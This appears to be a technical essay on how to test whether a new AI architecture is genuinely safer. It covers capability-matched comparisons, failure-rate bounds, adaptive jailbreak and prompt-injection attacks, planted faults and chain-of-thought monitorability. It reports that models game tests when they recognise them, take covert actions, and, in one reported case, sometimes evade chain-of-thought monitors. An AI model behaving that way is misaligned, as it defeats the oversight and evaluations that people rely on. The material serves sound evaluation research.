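Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability more closely than a typical capability benchmark did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track capability or training compute. A developer can raise scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and present the result as safety progress, which they call "safetywashing". Where the correlation is negative, a new architecture can look safer only because it is less capable. For example, it will probably answer fewer questions about biological weapons correctly.

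Those models are now old, but later audits also give reasons to distrust a general safety score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks covered the same 18 models and ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 at declining harmful tasks but among the worst at resisting instructions hidden in the material it read. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar pattern across 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label ranked models inconsistently, unlike capability benchmarks with the same label. The paper notes that safety may have many separate dimensions, so the disagreement need not mean the benchmarks are badly made. In that case, averaging the scores would hide changes in the one dimension the design is supposed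 to improve.

Wang and colleagues also found a fault in one benchmark's scoring rule. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents at work as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of them are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} \approx 0.69$$

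which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Testers can catch this by first scoring a system that refuses everything, one that approves everything and one that answers at random.

### Comparing safety at equal capability

Greater capability can improve or reduce safety. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, models with more academic knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a rank correlation of +0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, because GPT-2 cannot help design a weapon.

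To tell whether the new design is safer or just less capable, a team can build the conventional baseline at several sizes and find the one that matches the new design's task success. The figures below are invented.

| System | Tasks completed | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 8 billion weights | 58% | 1.0% |
| Baseline, 16 billion weights | 66% | 1.5% |
| Baseline, 30 billion weights | 73% | 2.0% |
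| Design A, 30 billion weights | 66% | 1.4% |
| Design B, 30 billion weights | 66% | 0.4% |

Design A has 30% fewer violations than the baseline of its own size. But the 16-billion-weight baseline completes as many tasks as A with almost the same violation rate, so a buyer could get nearly all of A's safety from a smaller and probably cheaper conventional model. Design B has about a quarter of that baseline's violations, and lower capability does not explain the difference. If larger baselines had fewer violations than smaller ones, comparing models of the same size would instead understate the safer design's advantage.

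The team should match models' capability on the same kind of work in which it counts violations. Wang and colleagues adjusted for academic knowledge, but warned that this does not measure tool use or planning. They also showed how unreliable a trend from a few models can be. They found a strong trade-off between two benchmarks with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but almost no correlation with 18 (+0.02). When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A curve through three baselines is therefore only a rough guide.

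A design that gives up early has fewer chances to do harm, so testers should report violations per opportunity as well as per task. An opportunity could be, for example, an encounter with a file that would help with the task but is off limits.

### Removing the constraint

The most direct way to find out which part of a design makes it safer is to run the same system with the architectural constraint removed, since equal capability does not show this. This test avoids much of the trouble with comparing different models. For example, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, correlated 95.5% with accuracy across language models. The score may still isolate confidence when researchers compare two methods on a single model.

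Removing the constraint is easy when it is ordinary software around a model, such as CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from changing an agent's plan. Some constraints are built in during training, as in sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero. Developers then have to train a second model without the constraint. For the coding assistant, testers would give all 40 services every permission and change nothing else. They would run this version on an isolated network because it may be dangerous.

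If the system also has safety training, the team needs to test four versions: one with both the constraint and the training, one with each alone, and one with neither. A case from image recognition shows why. Adversarial examples are images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier also learns from such images. Thermometer encoding, a structural defence, changes the form in which a network receives each pixel. Its inventors reported that a network with both defences classified 80% of altered images correctly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced this accuracy to 30% with an attack suited to the encoding. Adversarial training alone achieved 50%, and thermometer encoding alone 0%. The encoding therefore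 gave no protection on its own, and adding it to adversarial training made the network less robust, because the network had trained against attacks that were too weak.

Another useful control replaces the constraint with one that interferes just as much but at random. A checker that blocks 10% of an agent's actions will prevent some violations even if it picks them at random. Suppose violations occur on 2.0% of tasks without a checker, 1.8% with a random one and 0.5% with the real one. Most of the improvement then comes from how the real checker chooses which actions to block. If the random checker instead brought the rate down to 0.6%, the benefit would come mainly from the agent doing less. The version without a checker should also get the computing power that the checker would have used.

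### Ordinary use and clean results

In the mildest stress test, testers sample ordinary tasks from the intended use, run each system on them, and record both violations and the harmless actions that the design blocks. A system that fails needs no further testing, but passing is weaker evidence of safety than people often think.

If a system has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

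$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 trials produce no failures, a failure rate above about 1% is hard to reconcile with the result, because at a 1% rate a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A test with one failure is still useful, but the team then needs more trials to reach the same bound.

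| Upper bound | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 770 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |

The same reasoning applies to the coding assistant. At 30 billion weights, it exceeded its permissions on 16 of 4,000 tasks. This 0.4% rate is below the 0.5% limit, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.6%. The team could claim to have met the limit only if the assistant had committed 12 or fewer violations.

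Whether a bound on the failure rate is low enough depends on how much people will use the system. At a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 100 means an expected 10,000 failures a day, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the tasks represent the intended use, and both conditions are easy to break. Running ten scenarios 30 times each does not give 300 independent trials. If the correlation between one scenario's runs were 0.2, the 300 runs would be equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 7%. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases and derives a bound of about 0.5%, but states that the bound applies only to the mixture of prompts and models tested.

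Repeated attempts can also produce a clean result by chance, just as reporting the best of 20 measures can. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, and its developers make ten changes that don't affect that rate, running 300 new trials after each. The chance of at least one round with no failures is about 40%. Developers should therefore report every round.

A constraint may also be tested far fewer times than the number of tasks suggests. Suppose the assistant completes 4,000 tasks without a violation, but its services try to exceed their permissions only 200 times. The permission system has blocked all 200 attempts, but it could still let through up to 1.5% of such attempts. If a new model made ten times as many attempts, violations could rise tenfold without any change in the permission system. Testers should therefore report how many attempts occur as well as how many succeed.

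Testing components separately does not easily reduce the number of trials needed. If a planner and a checker each pass 3,000 trials without failure, each has a failure rate bound of 0.1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives a joint failure rate of at most one in a million, but this assumes that their failures are unrelated. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound from earlier work that does not need this assumption. For this pair it is about $3/6{,}000$, or one in 2,000, the same as 6,000 failure-free tests of the whole system would give. Models adapted from one foundation model may well share blind spots, so the more cautious bound of one in 2,000 is the better one to use here.

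### Rare inputs

Random samples contain few unusual cases, so testers next look for them deliberately. Training adjusts a model to do well on average, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can leave very bad behaviour on a small share of inputs.

Suppose 1% of coding tasks involve an expired password, and the assistant breaks its limits on 2% of these tasks and never on others. Its overall failure rate is 0.02%. A random sample of 2,000 tasks would contain about 20 expired-password tasks and probably no failures. If the testers instead make half of the sample expired-password tasks, they can expect about 20 failures. Multiplying the 2% failure rate on these tasks by the 1% of real tasks that involve expired passwords gives the right overall rate.

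This is a simple form of importance sampling, in which testers draw suspicious inputs more often and then weight the results to reflect normal use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used this method to compare models on school mathematics problems that they almost always solve. On one type of problem, it estimated failure rates of 0.0254% for a version of GPT-OSS and 0.0614% for a Qwen model. An ordinary benchmark would show nearly 100% accuracy for both.

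The method saves the most work when failures are concentrated and testers know where to look. In the password example, the other 1,000 tasks produced no failures, but that result alone is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% on everything else. The estimate of 0.02% may be correct, but the tests support a much weaker guarantee.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures risk on a continuous scale, instead of counting only outright failures, to get more information from each test. Risk measured this way grows predictably with the number of queries, so researchers can forecast it for a much larger deployment. For an architecture, a comparable measure might be how close the checker came to approving a forbidden action. Such a forecast still depends on the trend continuing beyond the tested range.

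### Adaptive tests

None of these methods is enough against someone trying to break the system. If one input in a million defeats a safeguard, ordinary users may rarely encounter it, but an attacker can search for it and then use it repeatedly. In adaptive tests, people with full knowledge of the design therefore try to make the claimed safety property fail.

The main lesson comes from image recognition, where Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. They defeated six completely and one partially, all within the threat models that the inventors had chosen. Most attacks at the time found changes that fooled the classifier by following the gradient, which indicates how each small change to an image affects the classifier's answer. The defeated defences hid or distorted the gradient, so standard attacks failed and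 the defences looked robust. But images that fooled the classifier still existed, and other methods could find them.

Researchers used five common signs of gradient obfuscation as a checklist and treated a defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argued that the signs do not cover every case, so passing the checklist is weak evidence that a defence is sound.

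By 2020, inventors ran adaptive tests on nearly all new defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless defeated all 13 defences they examined, using only known tools. Many inventors had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each design needs its own analysis.

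The same thing has happened with safeguards for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's limits, and prompt injections, in which outsiders hide instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table shows some of these results beside the 2018 ones.

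| Defence | Measure | Fixed or original tests | Adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (images) | Altered images classified correctly | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (images) | Altered images classified correctly | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (images) | Altered images classified correctly | 32.8% | 0% |
| Spotlighting, which marks trusted text | Attacks that succeed | 1% | Above 95% |
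| MetaSecAlign, which trains against known attacks | Attacks that succeed | 2% | 96% |

Tests of a defence called MELON show how much secrecy can improve a defence's results. MELON runs an agent twice, once with a hidden substitute task, and compares the agent's actions in the two runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when they were designed without knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time when they were designed with full knowledge of it.

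The 12 defences mostly change a model's instructions or training, or add a detector that is itself a neural network. None rebuilds a whole system from bounded parts. A permission system written in ordinary code may do better, because a persuasive prompt can't make it grant an exception. But an attacker may find a programming error, or use a service with broad permissions to do something harmful that those permissions allow. Adding more layers of defence isn't necessarily enough. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that several weak defences together were not much stronger than each one alone, and Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors.

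These results suggest several rules for a demonstration:

- Adaptive testing starts after the design is final, and testers get its documentation, its code and as many queries as they want. Any later fix requires a new round.
- People take part as well as programs. On a selection of cases, automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition with over 500 entrants together succeeded every time.
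- Testers score each task by the most successful attack on it. If three attacks each work on a different 20% of tasks, an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on 60%, although the average is 20%.
- The baseline faces an equally determined team with the same budget and prizes. Otherwise the safer design may look worse only because more people tried to break it.
- Somebody reads the apparent successes and failures, because automatic graders are models that an attack can also fool.

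Even a thorough search cannot prove that a design has no weaknesses. A team should therefore publish how much effort the testers spent and how their success changed over time. If the testers broke the baseline in two days but had not broken the safer design after 60, that is useful evidence. If they were still finding new weaknesses on the last day, the test ended too soon.

### Training pressure

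Developers keep training their systems after a safety test, and that training may reward behavior the safety property forbids. A team can test both designs by training them further on tasks that are easier to finish by violating the property, rewarding only completion, and measuring attempted and successful violations at regular intervals.

For example, the conventional agent's violations might rise from 2% of tasks to 30%. The coding assistant's services might try to exceed their permissions on 40% of tasks but succeed on only 0.4%. This would strongly support the claim that the assistant's structure keeps misbehaving models within their permissions, but it would also show that the structure does not make them behave well. A cognitive emulation needs a different measure because its safety depends on readable reasoning. Testers would check whether reviewers can still predict its actions from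 the steps it writes down, since training could favour steps that read well but have little to do with the action.

Experience with safety training suggests that this test matters. In the 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against covert actions before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Across 26 evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, according to the LessWrong post on the paper. The baseline was strong because the team started with the production versions of the models, as *Can you just train models not to scheme?* explains. However, DAIR.AI's summary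 of the paper reports that later training for capability eroded the improvement. An architecture whose limits lie outside the weights might hold up better under such training, which would be an advantage if a test confirmed it.

### Planted faults

Some designs are supposed to expose misbehaviour rather than prevent it. Researchers can test such a design by planting a fault, such as a hidden goal in one service, a planner that misreports its budget, or a checker that approves anything containing a secret phrase. A separate team then looks for the fault using only the tools the architecture provides.

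Some copies should contain no fault, and the reviewers should not know which. If they find the fault in 27 of 30 altered copies but also report one in 20 of 30 clean copies, they are mostly guessing "faulty". The conventional baseline should be tested the same way. If reviewers find the fault in 26 of 30 altered copies of the baseline, with no more false alarms than for the new architecture, the new architecture has added almost nothing. Planting the fault before safety training can also show whether the training removes it. According to DAIR.AI's summary, hidden goals could persist through the training against covert actions.

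Planted faults can also help estimate how many natural ones remain. If reviewers find 20 of 25 planted faults (80%) and eight faults that nobody planted, there may be about ten natural faults, two of them still hidden. This assumes natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. People tend to plant faults they can describe, so the true number may be higher.

### Models that recognise tests

All these tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research says the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations complicates its results, and according to the DAIR.AI summary, this awareness probably accounts for part of the improvement. The fall from 13.0% to 0.4% may therefore overstate how much better the models would behave in use.

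More recent models are even more sensitive. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026, on LessWrong) tested whether models would take a forbidden shortcut in a task built to tempt them. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within months, so choosing a different supplier's model is unlikely to avoid the problem for long.

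Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a comparison by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respected warnings, then looked for similar situations in anonymised records of real coding work. Every model did worse in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

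Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs in which they thought they should resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for an attack. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also recommends reporting what models think a test measures instead of one overall rate of awareness.

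Reading a model's reasoning will miss some cases of test awareness because, as *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* notes, a model can act on its awareness without mentioning it. Researchers can partly address this by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, internal measurements suggested awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios. Suppressing this awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that more realistic tests help but are not enough.

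Structural constraints have the advantage that testers can check them without deceiving the models. If the claim is that permissions hold whatever the services try to do, testers can openly order the services to break them. It then matters much less whether the models recognise the test. They might still hold back, so testers should use models they have trained to attack and confirm that the attacks succeed when the permissions are off.

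Claims about behaviour don't have this advantage, so the team can run every task in pairs, with and without signs of a test, and report the difference for each design. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends rewriting test tasks to look like real use, varying their templates and including controls with no safety content. Two designs may also differ in how easily they recognise a test. A service that sees only one file has fewer clues than an agent that sees the whole task, so the same test could influence the baseline agent more.

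### When average-case evidence is enough

Developers may object that these tests demand too much. Most users are not experts with unlimited time and the source code, and a safeguard that stops ordinary attackers is worth having even if a specialist can defeat it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examined whether defences that fail against a fully informed attacker might still work against a weaker one. Nasr and colleagues also concede that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks, although none of the detectors they tested withstood strong ones. A worst-case test that both designs fail also cannot show any difference between them.

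It is best to state the weaker claim and test it. For example, a company could claim that outsiders with no knowledge of the design and 100 attempts succeed a quarter as often as against the baseline. But the restrictions on attackers have to be realistic. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should at least let attackers know the architecture and training method and send queries to the system. They also argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a system more robust. A delay of ten weeks, however, might matter to a bank that changes its passwords every month.

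Average-case evidence is enough when nobody benefits from causing the failure, each failure is cheap to reverse, the test tasks resemble actual use, and operators would notice a rising failure rate in time to stop the system. If an accidental violation costs $20 to undo and happens on 0.1% of a million tasks, the total cost is $20,000, and a good random sample can establish the rate. If a leak would cost $50 million, the expected loss over a million tasks is $50 million even at a rate of one in a million. Confirming a rate that low would take about three million trials without a leak.

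A design that depends on a checker needs adaptive tests even if every user is honest, because a capable planner's search tends to find the checker's mistakes, just as it finds errors in Dalrymple's world model.

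## Showing that the result holds at larger scale and in use

Developers usually test a new architecture on models much smaller than the ones they hope to build with it, because large training runs are expensive. People will later use a bigger version on longer jobs, perhaps with less human review. These differences can change both how much capability the design gives up and how much safety it adds. A team has to measure the two trends separately, because one may improve while the other gets worse.

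### Building a scale ladder

A scale ladder is a series of models of increasing size that a team trains with the same recipe to see how results change with scale. The team needs one ladder for the safer design and another for the baseline, with matching compute budgets. It might train each design with $10^{18}$, $10^{19}$, $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It then fits a capability curve and a safety curve to each design's results.

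Scaling curves fitted to conventional models may not hold for a new design. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found that standard formulas for forecasting benchmark scores did very badly on architectures they had not been fitted to. A team therefore cannot train one small version of the safer design and assume it will improve with scale as a transformer does.

The best check on a fitted curve is to hold out the largest model. The team fits the curve to the smaller models, publishes a forecast with a margin of error, and only then trains the largest one. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes such a test with models of particle-physics data. The researchers fitted their curve to runs of at most $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute. All five had losses within 0.66% of the forecast. This is encouraging, but the test covered only the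 loss of one architecture on one kind of data.

A team also has to choose which curve to fit, and it needs to set aside some models for that choice alone. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted their curves to models with 4 to 34 million weights, checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and kept the 268 million size for the final test. The choice of curve can matter a good deal. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two kinds of curve to 221 models with up to 4 billion weights and forecast the loss of larger ones, with an average error of 1.34% for one curve and 0.79% for the other. A team that picked the better curve after seeing the largest models' results would no longer be forecasting them.

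Small models also need more tuning than large ones. In experiments by Lourie and colleagues, the share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no reliable trend across sizes. A rough trend appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256.

This difference can make a new design look better than it is. If poor tuning hurts a team's small models more than its larger ones, the fitted curve will be too steep and forecast too much improvement. Researchers should tune the smallest models most thoroughly, for both designs.

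Forecasts get less accurate as the target model gets larger relative to the small models used to predict it. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used a ladder of small models to forecast a larger model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The error was 1.3% when the ladder used 3.2% as much compute as the larger model, and about 12% when it used 0.1%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further a forecast extends. It suggests repeating runs from different random starts and checking the errors for a pattern, which would indicate that the curve is bending.

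Predicting a model's loss accurately does not guarantee an accurate prediction of how well it will perform useful tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. The team should therefore report the tasks for which it found no stable trend.

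### How the compute multiplier changes

Suppose that a safer design and its baseline perform equally well at $10^{21}$ FLOP, so the compute multiplier there is 1. The baseline's loss exponent is 0.050 and the safer design's is 0.048. If the two have the same irreducible loss, then to match a baseline trained with compute $C$, the safer design needs $m$ times as much, where

$$\left(\frac{mC}{10^{21}}\right)^{-0.048} = \left(\frac{C}{10^{21}}\right)^{-0.050}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \left(\frac{C}{10^{21}}\right)^{0.050/0.048\,-\,1}$$

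When the baseline reaches $10^{26}$ FLOP, $m$ is $(10^5)^{0.0417}$, or about 1.6.

| Baseline's compute (FLOP) | Compute multiplier for the safer design |
|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 0.75 |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.00 |
| $10^{23}$ | 1.21 |
| $10^{26}$ | 1.62 |
| $10^{28}$ | 1.96 |

A company that tested the safer design only at $10^{18}$ FLOP would conclude that it saves a quarter of the compute. At $10^{26}$ FLOP, the same design would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to about $162 million.

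A difference this small between exponents is hard to measure. From $10^{18}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP, the ratio between the two reducible losses changes by only about 1.4%, which poor tuning could easily hide. If the team knew only that the safer design's exponent was between 0.046 and 0.050, the multiplier at $10^{26}$ FLOP could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7. The team should report that range, because reporting only 1.6 would overstate the precision of the estimate.

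The ranking of architectures has changed with scale before. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion weights. The table shows scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, for the standard transformer and the Evolved Transformer, whose structure came from an automated search.

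| Size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer led at the two smallest sizes and trailed at the other three, even though its Large version used 44% more operations than the standard transformer's. Another design, the MLP-Mixer, predicted text better as it grew, but its average on a related set of tests fell from 65.4 at the Small size to 57.3 at XL. The standard transformer improved fastest with compute, although it was not the best at every size. Tay and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps and admitted that they had scaled up their largest Switch Transformer badly, so the exact rates of improvement may not apply to current models. But they found that designs close to the standard transformer tended to scale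 like it, while larger departures, which include most safety-motivated architectures, often did not.

A new design's advantage can also grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared small transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times to reach a better one. The other changes tested across model sizes, including the main refinements to the transformer since 2017, saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. All of these models had fewer than 30 million weights, and better tuning might have narrowed the LSTM's disadvantage. Still, testing only the smallest models would have understated the transformer's advantage. A team should not abandon a safer design because it needs much more compute than a standard one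 at small scale if that ratio falls steadily as the models grow.

### A separate trend for safety

The imaginary coding assistant with 40 services shows how a safety advantage can shrink even as the system gets safer. From 30 to 120 billion weights, the baseline's violation rate fell from 2.0% to 0.6% and the assistant's from 0.4% to 0.3%. If each rate fell by the same factor with another fourfold increase in size, the baseline would reach 0.18% at 480 billion weights and the assistant about 0.23%, so a buyer who wanted the fewest violations would choose the baseline.

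These forecasts rest on very few events. The assistant's two rates come from 16 and 12 violations, each in 4,000 tasks. At 480 billion weights, chance variation in the counts alone gives a 95% range of 0.07% to 0.77% for the assistant and 0.08% to 0.41% for the baseline, so the data do not show which would be safer. The true uncertainty is larger, because two points cannot show whether the trend is a straight line.

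Measuring rare failures therefore takes more testing than measuring capability. Running four times as many tasks at each size would narrow the assistant's range to roughly 0.12% to 0.42%, if the rates stayed the same. Attempts to exceed permissions are more common than successes, so their trend will be clearer, but that trend does not measure containment.

The held-out test also works for safety. The team should publish the violation rate it expects for each design, and the range it would accept, before it tests the largest model. A result outside the range counts against the trend even if the system is safer than expected, because the team has misunderstood what the rate depends on. If the range is as wide as 0.07% to 0.77%, a result inside it shows very little.

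### Four kinds of growth

A system can grow in several ways, and a design that copes with one may fail under another.

| What grows | How to vary it | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Use larger base models with the same recipe and tasks | A planner becomes able to find its checker's mistakes |
| Reinforcement learning | Save and test the model at several points during training | Training rewards attempts to get around limits, or makes reasoning harder to read |
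| Task length | Set jobs of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps | Small error rates build up over the job |
| Number of components | Build versions with 10, 40 and 400 services | Services interact in ways that nobody tested |

Forty services can form 780 pairs, and 400 can form 79,800, so testing every pair becomes impractical as a system grows. The number of components also affects capability. Ngo's dilemma, that services may be either too powerful to be safe or too weak to compete, could be solvable at one model size but not at another.

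If a company enlarges its model and doubles its reinforcement learning at the same time, nobody can tell which change caused a rise in violations. The team should start from one standard configuration and vary one kind of growth at a time. With four kinds of growth at three levels each, this takes nine configurations, compared with 81 for every combination. The team should then add a tenth, with all four at their highest level, because some problems may appear only when the kinds of growth are combined. For example, a large model may keep to its limits on short jobs and a small one on long jobs, while a large model on a long job is capable enough and runs long enough to get around them.

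### Readable reasoning as a test case

Many conventional models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer or action. A second model can monitor this text for signs of intended misbehaviour. Monitorability, or how well the monitor can tell what the first model is doing, is a safety property that can change with scale and training. It matters for new architectures because some designs, such as cognitive emulation, rely on readable steps.

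Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explained why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. While a transformer produces one token, information moves through its layers in one direction, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which the model can read back. The model therefore needs to write down some of its reasoning on hard tasks, but on easier ones it may do so without needing to, and that tendency could disappear.

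Korbak and colleagues also warned that monitorability is fragile. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in plain English. Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable could be worse, because the text might then stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. Some new architectures can reason at length in internal numbers and may never need to write that reasoning down.

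OpenAI researchers developed a way to measure this property in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025. A model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In some tests, the task includes an added hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the model's answer. Other tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In a third set, the monitor has to determine a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

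The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. The 2025 researchers found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions.

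OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length, although Astra's reasoning remained less informative in two test environments. The gap was especially large at the "medium" reasoning setting, where Astra wrote much less than Sol. A team should report comparisons at both equal settings and equal length, because the first is closer to what customers will experience and the second isolates how informative the writing is.

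OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form of its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot control the form of its reasoning probably cannot disguise it either. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

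Astra's behaviour improved while its reasoning became less informative. In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's lower count could partly reflect actions the monitor missed, since OpenAI's production monitor reads reasoning as well as actions, but many serious actions are visible without the reasoning.

The cause of the rise in controllability is still uncertain. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing a token. This would allow more reasoning between written words. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the rise, but is still investigating. The experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Outsiders cannot settle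 the question because nobody has published a matched comparison of Astra with and without the loops.

Experiments suggest that the effect of training on monitorability depends on the data and methods used. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and found that gains in monitorability depended strongly on the training data. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that strengthens the statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, this restored most or all of the lost monitorability. Developers may therefore be able to repair a decline, but they need to test monitorability again after every major round of training because each round could change it.

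### Failures that build up

Violations build up over a long job just as ordinary mistakes do. If each step has probability $p$ of a violation and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep the risk for a 1,000-step job below 1%, the failure rate per step would have to be about 0.001%.

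Violations at different steps of a real job are rarely independent. Suppose that 1% of jobs involve a confusing permission file, that each step in those jobs has a 10% chance of a violation, and that no other job has any violations. The average rate is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of 100-step jobs contain a violation, because the violations are concentrated in the same few jobs. Each of those jobs contains about ten violations, which may matter more than the smaller share of jobs affected if the damage accumulates.

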